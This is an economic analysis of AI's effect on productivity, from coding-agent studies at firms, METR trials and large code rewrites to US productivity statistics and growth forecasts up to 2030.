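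Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* traces these statements and concludes that the forecast failed. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. It estimated in autumn 2025 that AI wrote about half of the lines the company merged, and 90 percent only on a minority of teams. The share was probably closer to 90 percent if single-use scripts were counted.

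Amodei's forecast was months too early even if it applied only to Anthropic. Redwood expected AI to reach 90 percent between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the forecast, and the "more than 80 percent" that Anthropic reported for May 2026 is close to that. The forecast was much further off for programmers generally, since agents wrote about half of the code in the JetBrains survey well over a year later. Still, Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from a few percent to more than 80 percent in about 15 months.

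### From the share of code to the amount of code

AI's share of the code does not tell us how much more engineers produce. If they write as much by hand as before and AI adds the rest, total output is

new output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ (1 − AI's share)

If engineers still write as much code themselves as before and AI writes 80 percent of the total, they produce five times as much code with AI as they did without it. If AI writes 90 percent, they produce ten times as much. But if AI only writes what the engineers would have written anyway, its share can reach 100 percent without any increase in output.

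Anthropic has reported both Claude's share of its code and how much code its engineers merge. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. If Claude wrote exactly 80 percent of that code, engineers would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as they did in 2024, which is hard to believe because they now mostly direct and review Claude's work. If the amount they write by hand has stayed level or fallen, Claude's share must be at least 87.5 percent, unless the company counts some of Claude's work as human work.

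Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate productivity gains. AI may use 50 lines for what a careful programmer does in 20, and people ask it for charts and small tools that they would never have bothered to write. For that reason, Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90 percent of the code. Researchers have since measured how much of the extra code ends up in finished software.

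### Coding and finished work at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows software work at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, from the first lines of code to the finished product. The data, from a company whose tools track engineering teams, contain about 300 million work events, such as saved code, completed tasks and meetings.

The study used staggered difference-in-differences, which relies on firms adopting AI at different times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one firm adopts agents in March and a similar one in September. Between those dates, pull requests rise by 28 percent at the first firm and 5 percent at the second. The 5 percent reflects whatever affected both firms, such as a busy season, so the estimated effect of agents is the remaining 23 percentage points. After September, the second firm can in turn be compared with firms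 that still have no agents. The final estimate averages many such comparisons.

Comparing firms with their own past cancels out lasting differences between them, but the method assumes that early adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as later ones. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the adoption date depends partly on how long security checks, legal approval and trials take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. The assumption could still fail if firms with urgent projects speed up these steps.

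Agents led firms to add 30 percent more lines of code, and increased commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Coding assistants, the older tools that suggest code as a programmer works, had smaller effects of 12, 9 and 5 percent respectively, and only the effect on commits was statistically significant. These are averages for whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools, so the gains for regular users were probably larger.

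Chen and Stratton measured finished work using records from Jira, a program where teams list their tasks. An "issue" might be a bug to fix or a button to add, and it counts as resolved once the code is in use. An "epic" is a whole feature or project. Firms did not finish significantly more issues or epics after adopting assistants or agents. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The true effect may be zero or a useful gain of several percent, but it is well short of the 30 percent increase in code.

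Teams might have completed the same number of issues while making each one bigger. Chen and Stratton checked for this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time did not change. But they could not measure how much customers valued the work.

Code review is part of the explanation. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and colleagues sent back a larger share of changes for revision and wrote more comments. A programmer with an agent can open more pull requests in a day, but someone still has to read them. Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment, so finished work per engineer did not clearly rise either. They rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in the firms' total staff and, less precisely, of more than 13.8 percent in their engineering staff.

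Jellyfish, the company that supplied the data, reports a much larger difference in its own benchmark study: the quarter of companies that had adopted AI most fully completed twice as many pull requests as low adopters. Deeper use may explain some of the gap between that figure and Chen and Stratton's 23 percent. But the benchmark simply compares companies, so some of the gap is probably also because stronger firms tend to adopt AI first.

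The data end in March 2026, when many firms had only recently adopted agents. Since then, agents' share of GitHub pull requests has more than doubled and the models have improved, so the effect on finished work may now be larger.

### How far faster coding can speed up delivery

Even without any slowdown in review, we should expect delivery to speed up much less than coding does. Programmers also have to work out what to build, test it, review it, fix what breaks and release it. If coding takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

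new delivery rate ÷ old delivery rate = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a feature takes 100 hours, 30 of them for coding. If AI makes coding twice as fast, the feature takes 85 hours, and the team delivers 18 percent more in the same time (100 ÷ 85 ≈ 1.18). If coding took no time at all, the feature would still need 70 hours, so delivery could rise by at most 43 percent. These gains depend heavily on how much of the work is coding.

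| Speed of coding | Rise in delivery if coding takes 30% of the time | Rise in delivery if coding takes 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 7% | 16% |
| 2 times | 18% | 43% |
| 5 times | 32% | 92% |
| 10 times | 37% | 117% |
| Instant | 43% | 150% |

In the first row, coding takes 30 percent of the time and becomes 1.3 times as fast. Delivery would then rise by about 7 percent, which is within the range that Chen and Stratton's estimates allow.

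Slower reviews would reduce the gain. Suppose 20 of the 100 hours go to review, and reviews take 50 percent longer because there is more code to check. The feature then needs 95 hours instead of 85, and the increase in delivery falls from 18 percent to 5 percent. In teams where a few senior engineers review everything and have no time to spare, faster coding may only lengthen the review queue.

The ceiling of 43 percent applies only if AI speeds up coding and no other work. Current agents also write tests, look for bugs and review code. If they doubled the speed of coding and increased the speed of the other 70 hours of work by 25 percent, the feature would take 71 hours and delivery would rise by 41 percent.

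### From code to releases on GitHub

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found larger gains than Chen and Stratton did, but these also shrank between the code and the finished product. The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to AI. For developers who adopted all three, output at each stage changed as follows.

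| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Seventeen times as much code led to only 30 percent more releases, which is roughly what the formula gives when coding is about a quarter of the work and comes to take almost no time. Demirer and colleagues attribute the small increase to the stages done by people, such as reviewing and launching. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the figure for releases excludes agents that work alone, because they cannot release software directly.

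Commits rose by 180 percent in this study and by only 20 percent in Chen and Stratton's. One reason is that Demirer and colleagues followed individual developers who had started using the tools, whereas Chen and Stratton followed whole firms. Another is that Demirer and colleagues mostly observed public projects, where a developer can start something new without asking anyone. People may also adopt an AI tool just as they begin a burst of work, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing adopters with developers who were equally active at the time, and by running the same analysis on coding tools that do not use AI.

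The researchers also examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for open-source programs. More new apps have been released since mid-2025, especially on Apple's and Chrome's stores, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased on any of the four sites, and a growing share of new apps attract almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, which can save them money.

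### METR's trials and surveys

The best-known experiment on AI coding tools is now mainly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, studied 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), although the programmers thought AI had made them faster.

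METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4 percent less for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI reduced task time by 6 percent overall, and by 12 percent on tasks where the developers had expected it to help a lot.

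METR considers its results unreliable, and they are probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, a saving of 90 percent. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

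Other methods give much higher numbers. In January 2026, seven of METR's technical staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks they did with Claude Code, according to an analysis of their session records. METR (2026) treats this as a rough upper limit, because people choose to give AI the tasks it does well, including some they would otherwise have skipped.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers in early 2026, asking how much faster AI made their tasks and, in several ways, how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value. The two can differ because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even though the chart adds little to the project. The value figures are closer to what economists mean by productivity.

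Even those estimates may be too high. Participants in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who knew this, gave the lowest estimates of value in the survey. METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more. It could check the public work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and they may be unusually keen on AI. The trials and the survey make it likely that AI now saves most experienced programmers time, but they do not establish how much.

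### The large rewrites of 2026

Some projects in 2026 went far faster than any of these averages suggest. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer did most of the work, with a team in support. The AI cost about $120,000, and the engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

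These projects avoided much of the work that slows ordinary software development. In a rewrite, the old program already defines what the new one has to do, so nobody needs to interview customers or settle arguments about features. Engineers can run existing tests on the new version, and an agent can keep correcting the code until the tests pass. But a team adding a new billing system has to decide how the system should behave and write the tests itself.

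Automated tests also replace much of the human review. A person reading 500 lines an hour would need more than 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, to read Bun's new code once, so nobody could have done it in 11 days. The tests can miss faults that no one thought to test for, and these may take months to appear.

The estimated savings are hard to interpret as well. Many companies would never have paid for a rewrite without AI, so not all the years of work it would have taken count as savings. Users of the new version may get better speed or reliability but few new functions. Both projects also belong to companies that sell AI coding tools (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025), and failed rewrites attract less publicity. Google's best example is similar. The company says that agents and engineers completed one complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could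 have a year earlier.

The rewrites fit the other evidence, because the gains were largest where people had least to decide and check. Companies could make more of their work resemble a rewrite by specifying it in more detail and testing it more thoroughly, and AI can help with both. That would be easiest for updating old systems and moving data between them, which take up a lot of programmers' time. It would help less with new products, where the team often learns what customers want only after customers try a first version.

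## What national productivity statistics show

Gains at firms and in software teams support the claim of faster growth only if they show up in the national figures. US output per hour has grown by about 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, faster than in the decade before but close to the average since 1947. Economists at the US Federal Reserve think most of the pickup has causes that predate generative AI. Productivity growth has been strongest in industries that make or use a lot of AI, but at least one of these industries was already far ahead of the rest before ChatGPT existed.

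### The latest figures

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.4 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The Bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly lower. Output per hour grew 2.8 percent over the four quarters of 2025, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, which reproduces the Bureau's figures.

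| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

The same release put productivity growth for the third quarter alone at 4.9 percent, up from the Bureau's first estimate of 3.6 percent. This rate is annualized, meaning it is how much productivity would rise if that quarter's pace lasted a whole year, which it seldom does.

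Later revisions also change the longer averages. Early in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left its output estimates unchanged. Together with a good final quarter, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, a cumulative difference of about 1 percent in output per hour. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues put AI's effect at 0.29 percent over three years, which is small enough that a routine revision could easily hide it.

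Productivity growth also varied widely within the total. Output per hour fell by 0.1 percent over the year in manufacturing but rose by 5.0 percent at nonfinancial corporations. The second figure is the one in the release that best supports the view that AI is already having a large effect. However, statisticians build that measure from corporate incomes, and profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent. Some of the apparent productivity gain may therefore come from high prices for scarce products such as chips, if the price indexes don't fully capture those prices.

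These are all figures for labour productivity, so some of the growth probably comes from extra equipment and not from TFP.

### The Federal Reserve staff paper

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, reviewed the evidence on data centre investment, AI adoption, prices, jobs and productivity. They published the paper in November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June. They find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects earlier developments. They still think it likely that AI will have large and lasting effects on productivity.

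One reason for the small effect is that most people don't use AI much at work. By early 2026, more than 40 percent of American workers used it in their jobs but only about 10 percent used it every day, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese press summary of the paper. Firms tend to use it in a few functions, such as IT, marketing and finance, and relatively little in research and development, where it could do the most for long-run growth.

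The other reason is timing, since the faster average in the table starts at the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The pandemic years brought remote work, a surge of new businesses and many job changes, any of which could have raised productivity. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, instead dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and calculates growth of 2.7 percent a year from then until the third quarter of 2025. That date fits AI better, but ChatGPT was only a few weeks old, and hardly any firm could have reorganised its work around a chatbot by then. The coding agents that have had the largest effects on software arrived only in 2025. Productivity also fell in 2022, so growth measured from the beginning of 2023 starts from a low point.

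The size of the pickup is also hard to explain with AI. Since 2019, output per hour has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster than in the previous business cycle, which had added about 5 percent to its level by the end of 2025. Earlier in this report, a rough calculation from surveys and experiments put the time saved by AI at 0.8 percent of the working week. Even if firms had turned all of that time into output, AI would account for less than a sixth of the pickup over that period. Its share of growth during 2026 could be larger, since firms now use far more of it.

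In March 2026, Goldman Sachs also found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the whole economy, although it found gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). The Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said in November that the construction boom was already raising demand and inflation, while productivity gains could ease prices only "in the future" (Schneider 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

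Some evidence does suggest that AI is raising productivity. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026), who work at the agency that compiles US GDP, estimated its effect indirectly from industry data in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, AI appears to raise productivity and save on inputs. The result was less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread, and uncertainty about that timing is also the main difficulty in interpreting the national pickup. The economist Jason Furman thinks a small productivity gain from AI is beginning to show, but calls the signs debatable.

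### Whether 12 industries show the effect of AI

The most widely quoted evidence for a larger effect comes from the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Its report of 6 November 2026 found that 12 industries with high exposure to AI produced about 83 percent of US productivity growth, while the other 52 grew weakly or shrank, according to 中金在线's *美国约83%的生产率增长来自12个高AI暴露行业 其余52个行业增长乏力甚至萎缩* (2026). 智通财经's *AI是引擎还是杀手？* (2026) reports that the bank measured productivity as output per employee and found that employment in AI-heavy industries had begun to fall.

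Productivity growth could be concentrated in the industries that use AI most even without AI, though we would also expect this pattern if AI raises productivity. Suppose the 12 industries that use AI most make up 30 percent of the economy and their productivity grows by 6 percent a year, while the rest grows by 0.5 percent. The 12 then contribute 1.8 points of growth and the others 0.35, so the 12 account for 84 percent. If they were growing just as fast in 2015, AI can't be the reason. We therefore need to check whether their lead has widened since firms started to use AI.

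Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, looked for a change in productivity trends by sorting US industries into three groups by exposure to AI. The high-exposure group contains information, finance, and professional and business services, while the low-exposure group includes construction, hotels and transport. Productivity seems to grow faster in the more exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. The note was published in July 2026, so it could miss a more recent change.

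The information sector is the best candidate for a real acceleration in productivity. It covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, including data centres. Output per worker there rose 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). But the sector had averaged 7.7 percent a year since 2010, against 1.2 percent for the economy, so its output per worker grew a little over six times as fast as the economy's in both periods.

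AI could therefore explain at most the extra 6 points of the 13.7 percent. If the sector makes up about 6 percent of GDP, those 6 points add roughly a third of a percentage point to national productivity growth. That would be a large effect for one small sector, but the estimate is based on a single year.

Some of the extra growth may also come from selling AI rather than using it. Suppose a bank pays $10 million for an AI service subscription. The AI company's contribution to GDP rises by about $10 million, less what it spends on electricity and other purchases. The bank's contribution falls by $10 million until the service helps it sell more or buy less of something else. Measured productivity then rises in the AI company's industry and falls in the bank's, even if the economy as a whole has gained nothing. Such purchases would produce growth concentrated in AI-heavy industries, with weakness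 elsewhere.

Morgan Stanley attributes the gains mainly to higher output and more capital per worker, according to 财联社's *海外研选日报1109* (2026). A data centre full of expensive chips needs few staff, so its output per employee is very high whether or not its customers become more productive. Employment has fallen, and firms may be replacing workers with AI, but technology companies have also been cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

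Morgan Stanley's finding is compatible with an early effect of AI, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the growth. Stronger evidence would be TFP growing faster than it used to in industries that buy AI, such as banking and law.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP before anyone becomes more productive by using it, because companies spend money building data centres and filling them with computers. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the effect of this spending. By the third quarter of 2026, the spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by an estimated total of only about 0.3 percent.

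Imports explain most of the difference. When an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount as an import, so GDP does not change. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes to imports. Carollo and colleagues put the share at about half, according to 金融界. At that share, about $50 billion of every $100 billion in extra spending would go to American output, instead of $25 billion, so Furman's estimate could be too low.

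Rising share prices have boosted GDP about as much as data-centre construction has, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Together they have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent in Furman's simulation. But private investment excluding data centres and computer and communications equipment fell from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP after 2023–24. One likely reason is higher interest rates, which the Federal Reserve raises partly in response to the extra demand from AI.

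Even the 0.3 percent is spread over more than two years, so construction has added little more than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. Spending adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If it levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP, Furman expects it to have raised GDP by about 0.45 percent by the end of 2028, after which the effect would stop growing.

Building data centres raises output but does not necessarily raise productivity. If electricians work an extra million hours on data centres and produce as much per hour as the average worker, output per hour stays the same. Output per hour rises once a data centre opens and sells computing with few employees, but much of that gain is the return on very expensive equipment. A larger rise in total factor productivity (TFP) requires customers to produce more with the same labour, equipment and purchased services. Claims of explosive growth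 depend mostly on this last gain, and the statistics so far show little sign of it.

### The productivity J-curve

Firms may also be making investments that the statistics don't count. McElheran and colleagues found that productivity initially fell at manufacturers that introduced AI. In a 2021 paper on the productivity J-curve, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson show how the same thing can happen to a whole economy. Firms that adopt a major new technology have to retrain staff and redesign their work. This takes up labour now and raises output later, as building a factory does, but most of it does not count as investment in GDP.

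In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers each produce $100,000 a year. In years 1 and 2, ten of them stop their normal work to redesign the firm around AI. The others become 5 percent more productive in year 2. By year 3 the redesign is finished, and all 100 workers are back at their normal jobs, where they are 15 percent more productive than at the start. The last column of the table values the redesign at the output that the ten workers gave up.

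| Year | Measured output | Change in measured output per worker | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | | $10 million |
| 1 | $9 million | −10% | $10 million |
| 2 | $9.45 million | +5% | $10.5 million |
| 3 | $11.5 million | +22% | $11.5 million |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in year 1, although the firm is producing as much as before if we count the redesign. In year 3, measured productivity jumps by 22 percent because the firm's hidden investment is now producing sales and the ten workers have returned, but the true increase is about 10 percent.

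This effect is probably moderate in the United States. If workers now spend 1 percent of their hours (24 minutes of a 40-hour week) learning AI and reorganising around it, and spent none three years ago, measured output per hour is about 1 percent too low. That would have lowered measured growth by about a third of a percentage point a year, which could hide gains as small as those in the firm surveys but not a productivity boom.

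The J-curve also doesn't show that a boom is coming, because a technology that never pays for itself would cause the same initial fall in productivity. Firms would spend just as much time trying to make it work, so only the later rise distinguishes a successful technology from a failed one.

### Prices, quality and free services

Statisticians measure real output by dividing revenue by a price index. This works poorly when a service changes quickly. Suppose a law firm used to charge $1,000 for a contract and, thanks to AI, now charges $500 for one that is just as good. If the price index records the 50 percent fall, real output is unchanged, and productivity rises because the lawyers need less time. If the index doesn't record the fall, the contract counts as half as much output, and the firm may look no more productive. Statisticians can make a similar mistake when a service improves and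 its price stays the same.

GDP does not count some of AI's benefits. A person who prepares a tax return with a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $300 is better off, but GDP falls by $300 unless the accountant finds other work. About half of American adults used AI outside work in 2025, according to the survey that 金融界 describes, so the total benefit could be large. This benefit differs from higher business productivity, however, and would not show up in company profits.

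Mismeasurement can hide an acceleration in growth only if the mismeasurement has become worse. The value of search engines, online maps and free video was also missing from GDP before 2022. AI would have to add more unmeasured value each year than those services did for the official rate to understate growth by more than it used to.

### The precedent of computers

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American businesses had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity had grown slowly since the early 1970s. The gain came in the mid-1990s, when growth in output per hour rose from about 1.5 percent to nearly 3 percent a year and stayed there for about ten years.

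Solow's paradox shows that weak productivity statistics in a technology's first years are poor evidence about its eventual effect. ChatGPT is only four years old. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI has the features both of earlier technologies that transformed many industries and of tools that speed up research, such as the microscope. They expect it to raise the level of productivity, but say its contribution to growth depends on how fast this happens. They add that the economy has historically been slow to absorb such technologies.

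AI could spread faster than computers did, since a firm can start using it through a web browser. Redesigning jobs and training people may still take years, though AI agents could do some of that work. But even if AI repeated the success of computers, growth would be far from explosive. During the computer boom, output per hour grew an extra 1.4 percentage points a year for ten years, which left it about 15 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and growth then slowed again.

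## How savings on tasks add up to national growth by 2030

National statistics describe the past, so economists forecast what AI will add to growth in the next few years by starting with what it saves on a single task. They then estimate what similar savings would add up to across the country. Most use the same short formula, but their results range from less than 0.1 to about 2 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year because they disagree about how much work AI can do, how widely firms will use it and how much it saves.

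### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a result the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a task becomes cheaper, TFP rises by roughly the percentage saved multiplied by the task's share of total spending. If bookkeeping accounts for 1 percent of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 20 percent, the country can produce what it did before with 0.2 percent fewer inputs, so TFP rises by about 0.2 percent. The rule holds for small savings in any efficient economy where doubling all inputs doubles output.

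Adding up the savings on all the tasks that AI affects gives

TFP gain ≈ labour share × fraction of tasks affected × share of those done with AI × cost saving on each

Forecasters include the labour share because they measure tasks as a fraction of the work people do, and wages make up only about 60 percent of GDP. Suppose AI can help with 20 percent of that work, firms use it half the time, and it saves 30 percent each time. The TFP gain is then 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 1.8 percent.

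That 1.8 percent is a one-time gain. If it arrives over ten years, it adds about 0.18 percentage points a year to growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. The gain is the same whether AI automates a task or helps a worker do it, as long as the cost falls by the same amount. Because the terms are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result, and modest disagreements about each can produce a large disagreement about the total.

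### Two forecasts from one formula

The best example is a pair of forecasts that first appeared in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, concluded that AI would raise productivity only slightly over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own inputs into the same formula and got a gain ten times as large. The figures in the table come from a comparison in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

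| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share in the affected work | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

An earlier version of Acemoglu's paper gave 0.71 percent, which the formula yields with a labour share of 57 percent. Acemoglu considers even these figures too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. With smaller savings on harder tasks, the gain falls below 0.53 percent.

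The share of tasks that AI can affect makes the most difference. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a 2023 study of which tasks a language model could speed up considerably. Aghion and Bunel used 60 percent for the United States, from a study of the abilities each job requires. That figure is a share of tasks, not of GDP, so they had to assume that the two are similar.

The share of tasks where AI is profitable is the weakest input in both papers. The 23 percent comes from a study of how often American firms would save money by replacing human inspection with computer vision at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel used the same study but assumed computing costs would fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent within ten years. The 23 percent is probably too low for language models, because an office can start using a chatbot for the price of a subscription, while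 a factory that wants cameras to spot faulty parts often has to pay for a custom system.

Acemoglu estimated the cost saving by averaging the results of two experiments, one with customer-support agents and one with professionals doing writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel added an experiment in which programmers gained 56 percent, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was so narrow. They also used the support agents' gain after several months, about 25 percent, instead of their 14 percent gain in the first month.

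Aghion and Bunel got anything from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by varying the first three inputs within the range of published studies. The formula therefore can't settle the argument, which is about which inputs to use. Both papers also rely on experiments with AI from 2023 or earlier, which couldn't work by itself for hours as current agents do, so Acemoglu's inputs in particular look low today.

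Aghion and Bunel checked their result against two earlier technologies. Annual growth in labour productivity rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when factories switched to electricity in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom. In both cases growth later fell below its old rate. Aghion and Bunel expect the boost from AI to be temporary too, unless AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas.

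### Fourteen forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. Their estimates of extra annual growth range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30, but ten of the 14 are 1.5 points or lower.

The low forecasts agree partly because they share inputs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast that AI will add 1.5 percent to American GDP by 2035 uses the 23 percent figure from the computer-vision study. So does an International Monetary Fund study's forecast of a gain of about 1 percent in Europe over five years. If that figure is too low, all of these forecasts are too low.

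Forecasters can get a much larger gain just by assuming that everyone uses AI, as Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek did in 2023. They assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work is 60 percent of the economy, which gives a gain of 18 percent over ten years. They then added one point of growth a year from faster innovation, for a total of about 2.8 points a year.

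The two highest forecasts, of 18 and 30 points, come from models in which AI takes over most or all human work within about 20 years. The 30-point forecast is the default result of a model from the research group Epoch AI. The model's lead author, Ege Erdil, did not personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. So most of the gap between 0.07 and 30 points comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Some of the forecasts are also for TFP and others for labour productivity or GDP, and they don't all cover the same country.

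Some estimates have since gone up. In 2024, Filippucci, Gal and Schief expected AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual American TFP growth. Their 2026 paper, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, projects gains separately for 65 industries and raises the estimate to up to 0.9 points. The projected gains are largest in services that depend on specialist knowledge and smallest in manual work.

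For the same reason, countries should gain by different amounts. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology sectors and adopt AI quickly. The estimate for countries such as Italy and Japan is 0.2 to 0.8 points.

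### The Anthropic Institute's model

The most detailed recent attempt is the model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026. It follows the US economy month by month to the start of 2030. In the model, AI directly affects only the tasks of cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. Other workers, such as electricians and cooks, feel the effects indirectly.

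The model has three main scenarios: modest, substantial and extreme. In the substantial one, AI can affect 30 percent of the work people do by 2030, and firms use it for 40 percent of that work. Where they use it, the cost saving is 0.45. This is a logarithm, and it means that a task costs 36 percent less, or that the same money buys 57 percent more of it. The formula then gives

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

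or a TFP gain of about 3 percent.

We can check the model's starting point against evidence from firms. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects 14 percent of tasks, that firms use it for 10 percent of those, and that the saving is 0.35 in the substantial scenario. This implies that AI had raised TFP by about 0.3 percent by then. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues put the labour productivity gain at 0.29 percent, so the model starts from a realistic level, although its 2030 values are assumptions.

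### Why GDP rises by more than TFP

In the substantial scenario, TFP in 2030 is 3.1 percent higher than it would be without AI, but GDP is 8.3 percent higher. Most of the difference comes from automation and the extra capital it requires.

Suppose a firm automates the job of a bookkeeper who earns $60,000 a year, using software and computers that cost $38,000 a year. If the bookkeeper finds another job that is worth $60,000, the economy still has the bookkeeping and gains $60,000 of other output, so GDP rises by $60,000. Only $22,000 of this is a productivity gain, because the other $38,000 pays for the additional equipment. If the bookkeeper doesn't find another job, GDP doesn't rise.

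The same thing happens on a large scale in the model. AI automates three-quarters of the tasks it performs, and the capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI. Unemployment is also 0.8 points higher, because some workers are still looking for new jobs. We can combine these effects with the growth calculation from the beginning of this report:

GDP gain ≈ 3.1 + (0.4 × 13.8) − (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 8.1 percent

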